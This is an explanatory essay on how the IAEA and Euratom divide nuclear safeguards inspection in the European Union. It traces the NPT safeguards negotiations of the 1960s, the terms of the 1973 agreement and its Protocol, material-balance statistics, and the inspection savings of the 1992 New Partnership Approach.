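# Independent IAEA conclusions and reliance on Euratom's findings after Iraq

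## Why two inspectorates check nuclear material in the European Union

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks, on behalf of the world's governments, that countries do not turn their civil nuclear material into weapons. In most countries, it works alongside a national office that keeps accounts of nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA. In the European Union, a regional body, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), does that job and also sends its own inspectors, who work for the European Commission, to nuclear plants. Two inspectorates therefore check the same material and the same accounts at a fuel factory in Germany or a reactor in Belgium.

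Euratom and the IAEA both carry out safeguards, the accounting, inspection and surveillance that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Euratom's findings are what it establishes about the material it checks. The IAEA has to go further and give its member states a safeguards conclusion, its own statement of what its verification has established. Governments have argued since the 1960s about how far that conclusion may rest on Euratom's findings. A global verifier of AI chips would face the same argument if a group of states offered it their own regional body's records.

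The IAEA's duty in Europe comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. These parties may still enrich uranium and separate plutonium for civil purposes, and West Germany would not have joined without that freedom. A country can therefore lawfully own material from which it could make a bomb, and much of verification consists of tracking that material.

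### The material balance

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. Its book inventory, the amount that should be there, is 500 + 300 − 290 = 510 kg. At the end of the year, the staff halt production and measure all the plutonium they can find, which comes to 508 kg. The 2 kg difference between the book inventory and the measured inventory is called the material unaccounted for.

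*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, sets out several possible explanations for that number. Someone may have taken the 2 kg, or it may be sitting in a pipe or a filter where nobody measured it. It is also possible that all 510 kg are present and the instruments read slightly low.

The maximum size of an innocent gap depends on the errors in all four figures. If, for example, each figure has a standard error of 0.3 per cent, the errors are 1.5 kg on the opening stock, 0.9 kg on receipts, just under 0.9 kg on shipments and 1.5 kg on the closing stock. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the whole balance is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.5 kg. A shortfall or surplus of 2 kg would then be unremarkable.

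An inspector who accepts one false alarm in every twenty balances where nothing was stolen has to ignore any shortfall below about 4.1 kg (1.645 standard errors). At that threshold, the inspector would catch a theft of exactly 4.1 kg only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. A theft would have to be about 8.2 kg for the inspector to catch it nineteen times in twenty.

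By coincidence that is close to 8 kg, the amount of plutonium the IAEA treats as one significant quantity. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of this amount, which is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The threshold is partly a convention, because someone has to choose the amount, the detection period and the statistical confidence required. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a state could still remove the same amount over a longer time.

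Errors also grow with the size of the plant, while the 8 kg figure stays the same. Spent reactor fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a plant that reprocesses 100 tons of it a year handles roughly a ton of plutonium, and a 1 per cent error on that is 10 kg. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1995 that the accounting methods then in use could not reliably reveal the loss of one bomb's worth a year from a plant much larger than that. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and checks of the plant's design to close off some of the routes by which material could leave, though nobody has found a good way to measure how much these help. The IAEA accepts this limit in its safeguards glossary, where it promises governments credible assurance and rules out absolute assurance.

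All of these calculations assume that the four figures are reported honestly. The operator weighs and samples the material, and an inspector decides which of the operator's figures to measure again. If that inspector answers to the countries that own the material, outsiders have some reason to doubt the figures even when the accounts balance exactly. The negotiators of the 1960s fought over this problem.

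### Soviet inspectors or no outside inspectors

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Euratom by a treaty signed in Rome in March 1957, the same year the IAEA came into being. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet diplomats who later negotiated the safeguards article, writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the six chose to inspect themselves, without foreigners, partly to keep out industrial spies. The United States accepted this arrangement. Under a 1958 agreement, it shipped enriched uranium to Euratom without involving the IAEA, although Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General, opposed this. In return, it obtained only a loosely worded promise that Euratom would consult the IAEA about making their two systems compatible.

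By the time treaty talks began, the Euratom countries had a working inspectorate and several reasons not to want another. Francis Perrin, the French High Commissioner for Atomic Energy, told his American counterpart in November 1964 that IAEA inspectors might come from any country, including Russia. George Bunn, the lawyer who led the American side in the informal talks on the safeguards article, writes in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that West Germany and Italy had the same objection. He adds that both governments had doubts about permanently giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. They also worried about a commercial disadvantage, because France, as a nuclear-weapon state, would escape IAEA inspection while its five partners and competitors would not.

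Bertrand Goldschmidt, who chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time, wrote in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1980) that the main Soviet aim in the negotiation was to verify that West Germany did not acquire nuclear weapons. The Soviets thought Euratom safeguards would let the Germans inspect themselves to some extent. In September 1966, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept IAEA safeguards if West Germany did the same. When American diplomats argued at the United Nations that autumn that Euratom's safeguards were as good as the IAEA's, the Soviet delegation replied that they amounted to inspection by allies. In December, William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told President Johnson that he understood why the Soviets could not accept Euratom safeguards, and recommended a determined effort to persuade the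 allies to accept the IAEA's.

The competence of Euratom's inspectors was not the issue. Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, said in a television interview that he had no doubt Euratom would prevent abuse on its own territory. But he had to convince 120 other countries, some of which might want to form small families of states and inspect themselves too. In a memorandum, the White House adviser Spurgeon Keeny called these imagined families Sovatom and Arabatom. This argument seems better than the Soviet one because it does not depend on suspicion of West Germany. Even if Euratom were entirely honest, excusing it from outside inspection would set a bad precedent, because the treaty's members would find it hard to refuse the next region that asked.

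### The safeguards article, 1965 to 1968

The United States submitted its first draft treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 17 August 1965. Its safeguards article only required parties to cooperate in facilitating the application of IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards" to peaceful nuclear activities, and all the delegations understood that "equivalent" meant Euratom. The head of the American delegation conceded that the article did not set out precise obligations. The Soviet draft of 24 September had no safeguards article.

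A declassified history of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, put online by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), describes steady pressure within Washington for compulsory safeguards, from the Atomic Energy Commission and Senator John Pastore. On 28 July 1966 Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, told the Geneva conference that the United States now wanted all non-nuclear parties to the treaty to accept them. The United States and the Soviet Union then broadly agreed that any safeguards in the treaty should be compulsory, but they spent the next eighteen months negotiating over the word "equivalent".

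Early in 1967 the Americans proposed that non-nuclear parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA safeguards "as soon as practicable", with a transition period in which the IAEA and Euratom would work out a joint system. The Soviets found this too weak, and the Euratom countries feared that it would break up their organisation. On 31 March the Americans showed their allies another draft, under which the IAEA would verify the regional system and would apply its own safeguards in full if the two bodies had not reached agreement within three years. The Euratom countries refused the deadline, which American officials called a guillotine. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, replaced it with a milder German version and took that to Roshchin, his Soviet counterpart, on 25 April. Roshchin rejected it outright, because the Soviet Union would not accept Euratom safeguards in the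 treaty even if the IAEA verified them.

According to Bunn, the idea of one inspectorate verifying another had come from Fisher, who compared it to the way a company's books are checked. The company's bookkeepers are responsible for the books, and outside public accountants check from time to time that the bookkeepers are doing their work properly. Euratom's inspectors would be the bookkeepers and the IAEA's inspectors the accountants. Some of the European experts who heard the idea were interested and others opposed it, and for the time being it changed no minds in Bonn or Rome.

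The comparison with auditing was shrewd, and it has outlasted the negotiation. It gave Euratom the daily inspection work and left the IAEA to sign off on the results, but it didn't specify how much the IAEA had to check for itself. An auditor can read the ledgers or count the stock, and much of the later dispute between the IAEA and Euratom is about how much counting the IAEA must do before it signs off.

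In May and June 1967, while the official talks were stuck, Bunn and a colleague met repeatedly with Timerbaev and another Soviet diplomat. On a mountain trip above Montreux, Timerbaev suggested that the treaty need not mention Euratom. It could let non-nuclear states make their safeguards agreements with the IAEA either individually or together with other states. Euratom's members could then negotiate as a group, and the treaty would still name only one inspectorate. The treaty that Latin American countries had just signed to keep their region free of nuclear weapons provided a neutral precedent, since it allowed "multilateral or bilateral" agreements with the IAEA.

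Neither the American nor the Soviet team had authority to propose this, so each reported the joint text to its own government as the other's draft, though Foster privately told Rusk the truth. Timerbaev recalls that the trick nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, each referred to the text as the other side's plan.

The two governments agreed on the rest of the treaty before they agreed on the safeguards article. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts in which that article had only a heading. (Bunn places this omission in 1966, but the history at the LBJ Presidential Library and Timerbaev both give the August date, and the order of the surrounding events supports them.) On 1 September, Roshchin formally handed Foster a safeguards article containing the "individually or together" wording. In October, the American ambassador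 in Brussels told the European Commission that Washington accepted the Soviet text because it would let the Euratom countries negotiate collectively and allow a satisfactory form of verification (Schaetzel, 1967, *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*).

The Euratom governments answered on 27 October with five principles. Two of them shaped what followed: safeguards should apply to nuclear material and not to facilities as such, and any agreement with the IAEA should rest on the IAEA's verification of Euratom safeguards. This made Fisher's idea about accountants part of an agreed European position.

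The meaning of verification remained unsettled. A West German memorandum of 21 November described the IAEA's role as, in effect, checking papers. Gromyko had let the Americans know that merely checking Euratom's papers would not satisfy the Soviet Union. The Americans wanted the IAEA to do much more than read reports, but without repeating Euratom's work. Fisher warned Rusk that the German reading went beyond the treaty and directly affected American interests, since the United States could hardly ask for inspection elsewhere, for instance under a ban on producing bomb material, after excusing its closest allies from it. By then, some State Department officials were ready to go back to an article that urged safeguards without requiring them, to avoid straining relations with West Germany and Italy.

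Two gestures helped end the deadlock. On 2 December President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those of direct importance to national security, so that the allies could not say they alone faced the risk of espionage. On 15 January 1968 Roshchin agreed to accept the latest American wording if Fisher would repeat in public his private remark that safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA could not conceivably be anything but IAEA safeguards. The Americans put a modified form of the remark into a statement of principles, and on 18 January both governments submitted complete drafts.

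The final text of the article requires every non-nuclear party to accept safeguards as set out in an agreement with the IAEA, which states may conclude "either individually or together with other States". It does not name Euratom. Under the principles that Fisher read out the same day, safeguards had to enable the IAEA to carry out its own responsibility of providing assurance that no diversion was taking place. To avoid needless duplication, the IAEA should make "appropriate use of existing records and safeguards", provided that it could in this way satisfy itself that nobody had diverted material to weapons. The Europeans could therefore keep their existing system, but the IAEA would decide whether the condition was met. Goldschmidt judged the concession to Euratom a small one because it put the regional system on a level with the national accounting systems of other countries, which the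 IAEA verifies in any case.

### Ratification as leverage

A state that signs a treaty of this kind is not bound by it until it ratifies. According to Bunn, the Euratom countries delayed ratification until the IAEA had negotiated general safeguards rules they could accept. The negotiations, held in Vienna in the early 1970s, produced INFCIRC/153, the standard text for agreements under the treaty. If the rules had not protected Euratom's position, its members could have stayed out of the treaty.

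The threat had weight because both superpowers needed West Germany in the treaty. Roshchin had told Foster privately that the Soviet Union would not ratify until West Germany had, and the Soviet Union gave up this condition only on 24 November 1969, four days before West Germany even signed. The United States had given up a source of leverage. Europe's reactors depended on American enriched uranium, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a letter to Euratom to hint that future supply might depend on an agreement with the IAEA. The Atomic Energy Commission had the hint removed, arguing that it could hurt the chances of the agreement it was meant to encourage.

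The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970 without the countries whose inspection had been most disputed. West Germany, Italy and Japan completed ratification only in 1975 and 1976. By then the IAEA, Euratom and its non-nuclear-weapon members had concluded the 1973 agreement, published as INFCIRC/193, which set out what Euratom's inspectors would do and what the IAEA's inspectors would be allowed to see.

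## What the 1973 agreement asks of the IAEA and of Euratom

Euratom, the IAEA and seven non-nuclear-weapon members of Euratom (Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) signed the agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The IAEA published it that September as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany...*. The first 26 articles set out what each party undertakes, and the next 72 give the procedures for records, reports and inspections. A Protocol of 25 more articles divides the inspection work between the two inspectorates and has the same legal force as the rest. The IAEA and Euratom also had to negotiate Subsidiary Arrangements, which are working documents with an attachment for each plant. They set details such as how often IAEA inspectors visit and where they may go.

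Euratom had to amend its safeguards regulations before the agreement could take effect. According to the European Commission (1977), the new regulation came into force only in January 1977.

The preamble reflects the quarrel of the 1960s. Euratom's task is to satisfy itself that nobody diverts material to weapons, and the IAEA's responsibility is to assure the international community that effective safeguards are in place. The preamble also repeats a condition that Euratom's members set when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the agreement with the IAEA must not affect their rights and obligations or Euratom's.

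### Article 3(b) and its two readings

Most of the later argument stems from Article 3(b). Under this article, the IAEA applies its safeguards so that, "in ascertaining that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons, it can verify the findings of Euratom's system. Its verification must include "independent measurements and observations", made according to the procedures in the agreement. It must also take "due account of the effectiveness" of Euratom's system. Article 31 adds that the IAEA must make "full use" of that system, and Article 4 obliges all parties to avoid unnecessary duplication.

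An advocate of relying on Euratom can argue that the IAEA has to verify Euratom's findings rather than the plutonium itself. On this reading, Euratom measures the material and reaches a result, and the IAEA checks that the result is sound. If Euratom's system works well, taking due account of that means checking less. Repeating a measurement that Euratom has already made properly would be unnecessary duplication and would hardly make full use of Euratom's system. The IAEA's own measurements would test Euratom's results, as an auditor counts a few items to test the books.

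The same sentence can also be read as support for independent IAEA checks. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings in the course of ascertaining that there has been no diversion, so ascertaining this is the IAEA's own task, and Euratom's findings are a means to it. The agreement requires the independent measurements. To take account of how effective Euratom's system is, the IAEA also has to assess it, and it would learn little about that from Euratom's reports alone. Article 2 gives the IAEA a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all peaceful nuclear material in these countries, and Article 74 allows it to make independent measurements of all of that material.

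The IAEA's own publications supported both sides. In 1971, its bulletin described almost identical wording in the standard agreement, INFCIRC/153. One passage explained that, with a national system in place, the IAEA "has merely to verify the findings" of that system. Another added that the IAEA would do this by making independent measurements and observations.

The wording does not allow the IAEA to accept Euratom's results without measuring anything, or to inspect as if Euratom did not exist. Article 3(b) does not specify how much independent checking the IAEA should do between those extremes, so the two inspectorates settle the amount in the Subsidiary Arrangements. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, notes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that these arrangements do not usually go to the IAEA's Board of Governors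 for approval. The governments that argued for years over the principle therefore left the amount of independent checking to officials.

Article 81 favours the IAEA on one point. It lists evidence relevant to how much the IAEA should inspect, including how well Euratom's reports agree with the IAEA's independent verification and how much material the IAEA has verified as unaccounted for. The IAEA therefore needs some measurements of its own before it can justify making fewer. But those measurements must follow the agreement's procedures, and the procedures in the Protocol are much more favourable to Euratom.

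### How the Protocol divides the work

Under Articles 6 to 8 of the Protocol, operators send their reports to Euratom, which checks and analyses them and keeps the central accounts. For accounting, each plant consists of one or more material balance areas, zones small enough to measure all the material that enters, leaves or stays. Every month Euratom sends the IAEA the changes in each area's inventory. After each stocktaking it also sends a material balance and a list of what the operator found. The IAEA builds its own inventory from these reports and its own inspections. Its inspectors may also read the operator's original records at the plant and compare them with what Euratom sent.

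Article 80 of the main agreement limits the IAEA's inspections, measured in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. A reactor can receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum is 30 times the square root of its inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger, but never less than 450 person-days. A plant with 510 kg of plutonium, like the one in the earlier example of a material balance, could receive up to 30 × √510, or about 677 person-days. Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium has a maximum only twice as high.

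The Protocol adds a second, lower ceiling. Article 11 requires the IAEA and Euratom to take Euratom's inspection effort into account when they decide how much the IAEA will do. Under Article 13, they agree on estimates of the effort each will make at each plant, and in normal conditions those estimates are the maximum. If they agreed on 200 person-days a year for the IAEA at the plutonium plant, the IAEA would give up about 477 of the person-days that Article 80 allows, in exchange for Euratom's work.

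That exchange explains the conditions in Article 13. The ceiling applies only while Euratom's information about its own system and the plants remains valid, the coordination continues, and Euratom keeps reporting and carries out the inspections it has promised. If the IAEA believes one of these conditions is no longer met, a Liaison Committee of officials from both bodies must meet as soon as possible, and it may propose new estimates. The Protocol allows for urgent action in the meantime, but it is less clear whether the IAEA could exceed the ceiling while the committee was still deliberating.

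Article 12 was meant to keep these estimates from being bargained over by having the two bodies calculate them with agreed rules and methods. This did not last, and by 1979 inspectors from the two bodies were working at some plants in joint teams, a compromise that did not fit the original rules. The European Commission (1979) explained that updating the rules could have upset arrangements reached after long and difficult discussions.

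Article 14 governs what IAEA inspectors do inside a plant. They come at the same time as Euratom's inspectors and attend only some of Euratom's inspections. Whenever the IAEA can achieve the purpose of a routine inspection by watching Euratom's inspectors at work, it must do so. If it can foresee needing to do more than watch, the two bodies must write the extra activity into the Subsidiary Arrangements. If an unforeseeable need arises during an inspection, IAEA inspectors may act at once, provided that they find this essential and urgent and that they could not otherwise achieve the inspection's purpose.

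The IAEA's inspectors make that judgement themselves, so Euratom's inspectors have no veto on the spot. But the exception is narrow, because it covers only unexpected problems. If a bad reading made the IAEA doubt one of Euratom's instruments, IAEA staff could use their own instrument at the first inspection. By the next inspection they would be expecting the problem, and they would have to negotiate a standing right to use their own. The Protocol also does not settle who decides whether watching is enough, and much of the dispute between reliance and independence is about that question.

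Euratom also largely controls scheduling. It draws up the general plan of inspections in cooperation with the IAEA, and the Protocol's rules on coordination apply even to the unannounced visits that the main agreement permits. Mildenstein concludes that the IAEA has a right to be present and observe, while Euratom keeps general control. This fairly describes routine inspections under the Protocol but omits the IAEA's useful right to advance information. Before an inspection, Euratom must tell the IAEA the number, type and contents of the items it will inspect, so that the IAEA can choose on statistical grounds which inspections to attend. Euratom gets this information from the operator.

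Under Article 21, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers for inspections that IAEA inspectors attended and its inspection reports for all the others. The opposite arrangement would be more useful for checking Euratom's work, since the raw notes in the working papers matter most when no IAEA inspector was present.

Under Article 22, the IAEA and Euratom take their samples of nuclear material together, from the same randomly selected batches. The IAEA may sample separately only if this helps to keep its inspection effort at the lowest practical level and the two bodies have agreed on it in advance. Doubt about Euratom's choice of batches is not a ground for separate sampling under this article. The IAEA's protection is in Article 18, which requires the two bodies to agree beforehand on how to make the random selection.

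### What the IAEA must be able to state

Article 30 requires the IAEA to state, as the technical result of this work, how much material was unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period and how accurate that figure is. For the plutonium plant in the earlier example, the IAEA would state that 2 kg were unaccounted for, give or take about 4.9 kg at 95 per cent confidence.

A statement of this kind is narrower than a safeguards conclusion. It gives the amount of material unaccounted for and an estimate of the error, and someone still has to judge whether these are good enough evidence that nobody has taken a bomb's worth of material. It also depends on other people's work more than is apparent from Article 30. Euratom has already reported a figure for the material unaccounted for in its own material balance. The error estimate depends on how well the plant's scales and instruments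 perform, and the operator keeps the calibration data. The IAEA can check these data and observe the calibration. If it checked nothing, it could still produce a statement in the correct form, but all the content would come from Euratom and the operator.

Article 19 gives the IAEA a reason not to do that. The Board of Governors may find, based on what the Director General reports, that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The Board does not need proof that a diversion took place. It may then use the procedure in the IAEA's Statute for states that break their safeguards obligations. Under that procedure, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), the Board reports the breach to all the IAEA's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.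 The Board can also cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment, and the Statute separately allows the IAEA to suspend a country's membership rights.

The Statute obliges the Board to report a breach, but if the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no breach, Article 19 lets the Board decide whether to report. The Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give Euratom or the country concerned every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

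The agreement also keeps a finding under Article 19 out of arbitration. Under Article 22, a five-member tribunal can settle most disputes about what the agreement means. The IAEA chooses two members, Euratom and its states choose two, and those four choose the fifth. Because Article 19 findings are excluded, the Board makes the final decision on whether the IAEA has seen enough. This is the best argument in the text for the IAEA's independence, because an inspectorate that has to tell its Board whether it can verify something needs its own grounds for the answer.

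Article 19 is poorly suited to everyday disagreements, though. The IAEA's Board, made up of governments, would hardly refer West Germany to the Security Council because Euratom had refused a second set of samples. A milder remedy is a special inspection, which the IAEA may make when Euratom's information is not adequate for the IAEA's task. It must consult Euratom first, and it needs Euratom's agreement to enter places not covered by routine inspections. If they disagree, the question can go to the Board or to arbitration, and in urgent cases the Board may demand immediate action. According to Mildenstein, member states strongly resisted special inspections and the IAEA has rarely made any. She also reports that nobody has ever taken a safeguards dispute to arbitration.

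### What Euratom gained beyond the standard agreement

Many of the terms that seem to favour Euratom are also in the standard agreement, which is reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Every country that signs the standard agreement must run a state system of accounting. The IAEA verifies that system's findings and makes independent measurements. It also takes due account of the system's quality, makes full use of it and avoids unnecessary duplication. Goldschmidt's view that the treaty had put Euratom on a level with national accounting systems describes the main articles well. The 1973 agreement differs from the standard one in smaller changes of wording and, above all, in its Protocol.

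| | Standard agreement | 1973 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the IAEA verifies | Findings of the state system of accounting | Findings of Euratom's system of safeguards |
| What it takes into account | The system's "technical effectiveness" | The system's "effectiveness" |
| Who examines plant designs | The IAEA | The IAEA and Euratom jointly |
| Who decides that material is used up or too dilute to matter | The IAEA | Euratom and the IAEA |
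| Advance notice of large transfers abroad | Required | Not required between the member states |
| Limit on routine inspection | The Article 80 formulas | Usually a lower, agreed figure |
| Usual way of inspecting | The IAEA's own checks | Watching Euratom's inspectors where that is enough |

The first row matters because a state system of accounting exists to keep good records, whereas the agreement calls Euratom's work "safeguards", the same term it uses for the IAEA's own work. Under Article 3(a), Euratom itself undertakes to cooperate in ascertaining that there has been no diversion. Euratom is subject to IAEA verification, as a national office is, but it is also a party to the agreement and shares in its purpose.

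The IAEA secretariat's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), a study of the various kinds of safeguards agreement, gives a legal reason for the difference. Euratom's institutions have regulatory and judicial powers that apply directly inside the member states, and they use them independently of those states' control. The IAEA therefore takes account of Euratom's accounting system and does not require each member to set up a separate one.

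The standard agreement also includes a limited test of independence. When the IAEA decides how often to inspect, it considers how far plant operators are "functionally independent" of the state system of accounting for nuclear material. Without that independence, an operator might in effect audit itself, for instance where a government laboratory runs a reactor and also keeps the national accounts. The agreement does not require this independence, but a country without it can expect more inspections.

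Euratom does well on this test, since its inspectors work for the European Commission and operators must report to them directly. But the test only covers independence from operators, so it does not address the Soviet Union's complaint, which was about governments. A national office can be entirely separate from the operators and still belong to the state the IAEA is supposed to check. Euratom is more independent of any single government than a national office can be, but not of its members as a group, and neither agreement has a criterion for that kind of independence.

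Euratom's members also gained from counting as a single territory. Other countries have to notify the IAEA before sending a large shipment of nuclear material abroad, so that inspectors can identify and seal it. A shipment from West Germany to Belgium needs no such notice, and the IAEA learns of it from the monthly reports. The rule on inspecting shipments appears to go further, because it exempts transfers "within the Community". The agreement defines the Community as all the territory where the Euratom treaty applies, which includes France, where the IAEA's safeguards were not compulsory.

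The lower ceiling and the rule on observation are probably worth more to Euratom than all the other changes together, because they affect what happens at every plant every year. Rusk had worried that other regions would ask for whatever Europe received, and Japan was the first to ask. While governments were drafting the standard agreement, a *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* recorded Japan's view that all countries and groups of countries should sign basically similar agreements, with inspection serving to verify each party's own system. Australia also wanted uniform safeguards without discrimination. Japan later obtained variations similar to Euratom's in its own agreement, as the IAEA noted in 1989. Because Japan is a single state with a national system, the Protocol's terms cannot have depended entirely on Euratom's being a body above governments.

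## The case for relying on Euratom's findings

The Protocol leaves most of the daily inspection work to Euratom, and Euratom's supporters think the IAEA should be content with that. If a competent outside body has already weighed a plant's plutonium, they argue, a second weighing costs about as much as the first and will probably give the same answer. The IAEA has a limited number of inspectors, and its members worry far more about some countries than about Belgium.

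### Powers over plant operators

The IAEA's rights in a German fuel plant come from an international agreement, while Euratom's come from European law, which binds the company that runs the plant. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, traces Euratom's system partly to American domestic controls, and describes how its officials deal directly with operators so that governments have less influence. The IAEA has to negotiate the detailed rules for each plant, whereas Euratom sets them. If an operator breaks them, the European Commission can issue a warning, withdraw assistance, take over the plant's operation or remove the nuclear material. It can also enforce an inspection through the European Court of Justice. The IAEA has no such power over companies and must take its complaints to governments.

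Euratom is also freer than the IAEA to decide how to inspect. *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty* (2001), a working paper for the European Parliament, reports that the 1976 safeguards regulation requires operators to describe their plants, keep accounts of all nuclear material, announce certain transfers in advance and take a physical inventory, typically once a year. The regulation does not fix what inspectors do or how often they come, so Euratom can change both when it sees a need, while the IAEA has to keep within its agreed ceiling.

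The Soviet Union had dismissed Euratom's safeguards as inspection by allies. One reply is that these allies had good reasons to watch one another. According to Ozga, parts of the French government feared a West German bomb, and France supported Euratom safeguards in the other member countries on security grounds while trying to keep them out of its own. Euratom's inspectors come from many member states. A government that wanted to take plutonium from a plant on its territory would have to deceive them or persuade the Commission to ignore it, and its neighbours would be among the first in danger. This seems a good answer to the fear that one government might cheat, but it is less reassuring to a country outside Europe that suspects the members of acting together.

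Some of the strongest praise for Euratom's competence comes from two officials of the IAEA's safeguards department, Thorstensen and Chitumbo. Their *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995) credits Euratom with more than thirty years' experience and with inspectors who are in the plants continuously or at intervals. These inspectors measure material, check plant designs and follow up discrepancies, and Euratom has its own laboratories for chemical analysis. Its staff also work on the figures before the IAEA sees them. *Verification of the Correctness and Completeness of Nuclear Operators' Declarations by EURATOM* (Meylemans, Koutsoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2014) describes how Euratom's staff check operators' declarations, audit the operators' measuring systems and answer the IAEA's queries.

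Euratom's best-known laboratories are less relevant to the IAEA than they look. The working paper lists two of them, at the Sellafield reprocessing plant in Britain and at La Hague in France, among the Commission's most expensive facilities. It estimates that Euratom spent over 70 per cent of its resources inspecting those two plants. Both are in nuclear-weapon states, so most of that effort did not help the IAEA reach conclusions about non-nuclear-weapon states such as Germany or Belgium.

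The working paper also applies the argument about duplication to Euratom itself. The operators at Sellafield and La Hague already had highly regarded laboratories, and the paper asks why Euratom could not have just monitored their analyses. An operator has an interest in its own figures, which is a reason to check them independently, but a suspicious government outside Europe could say the same of Euratom. The objection to duplication therefore gives no basis for deciding where repetition should stop.

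Euratom's safeguards director made perhaps the boldest version of the case in a speech that the working paper reports. He asked why the world's inspectors should concentrate on places where inspection is easy instead of where it is desirable. He suggested that in reliable regions the regional system could take the original responsibility and report to the IAEA, which could then concentrate on places where control was "desperately needed". This goes beyond the 1973 agreement, and someone would have to decide which regions are reliable. Rusk had worried about that kind of request.

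### What a second inspection adds

Suppose a store holds 300 containers and someone has emptied ten of them. An inspector who opens 30 at random has about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. If a second inspector opens the same 30, their combined chance is still about 66 per cent, provided the first was honest and competent, but it rises to about 90 per cent if the second opens 30 others.

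The IAEA and Euratom sample the same batches, so a repeated measurement is mainly a check on the first inspector. A second set of analyses can expose a bad laboratory or a dishonest inspector, but it does little to find material missing elsewhere in the plant. Someone who trusts Euratom will think an occasional repeat is enough.

Before 1992, Euratom and the IAEA used one of two inspection arrangements, depending on the type of plant. Under the observation regime, Euratom's inspectors did the work while IAEA inspectors watched, and under the joint-team regime, inspectors from both bodies did the work together. As a result, inspectors were present almost permanently at some plants.

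*Parlementair onderzoek naar de draagwijdte, de oorzaken en de gevolgen* (Ducarme and Van Rompaey, 1988), the report of a Belgian parliamentary inquiry, describes one such plant, Belgonucleaire's factory at Dessel, which made mixed-oxide fuel containing uranium and plutonium. Its managers told the visiting deputies that IAEA and Euratom inspectors were there four days out of five on average. Every week, the inspectors verified production and everything that had entered or left the plant. Every four weeks, they checked that 8 kg of plutonium had not disappeared since the last check, and twice a year the plant stopped production for a full inventory. An agent of the Belgian nuclear security service accompanied them to make sure they did not exceed their powers.

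In September 1991 the Liaison Committee of the IAEA and Euratom set up a working group to look for ways to cooperate better. In April 1992 the group recommended ending both regimes. Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe the duplication that led to this advice. Fuel factories took up 60 per cent of the inspection effort under the 1973 agreement, and the IAEA was spending far more time in some of them than it needed to.

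| Where the IAEA inspected | Earlier regime | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel factory in Germany | Observation | 450 | 65 |
| First mixed-oxide fuel factory | Joint team | About 650 | About 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel factory | Joint team | About 410 | 290 (in 1993) |
| All plants under the 1973 agreement | Both | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

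The most striking case is the uranium factory, where 450 person-days a year comes to nearly two IAEA inspectors every working day. Nobody could use the plant's low-enriched uranium in a bomb without enriching it further. The Protocol's preference for having IAEA inspectors watch Euratom's inspections was presumably meant to save effort. But a day spent watching still counted as a person-day, and the IAEA had more to watch when Euratom inspected more often.

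The laboratories also duplicated work. The IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis during inspections in the Euratom countries in 1990. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, for a total of more than 600, and judge that about half that total would have been enough. They also found that the two bodies were developing separate video surveillance systems.

On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. Under its main principle, "one job, one person", a single inspector from either body would do a task that had previously taken two, with quality checks so that both bodies could use the result. They would also share laboratories and replace some inspectors' visits with instruments, though Blix ruled out delegating the IAEA's tasks to Euratom.

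The savings were large, but some had causes other than the new approach. Two big plants had shut down by 1995, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate the effect of these closures from that of the approach. The three factories in the table account for 825 of the 1,800 person-days saved. At one of them, the effort fell from 650 person-days to 330, but the factory was not fully operating by then, and the IAEA had also dropped a particularly laborious method of following material through it.

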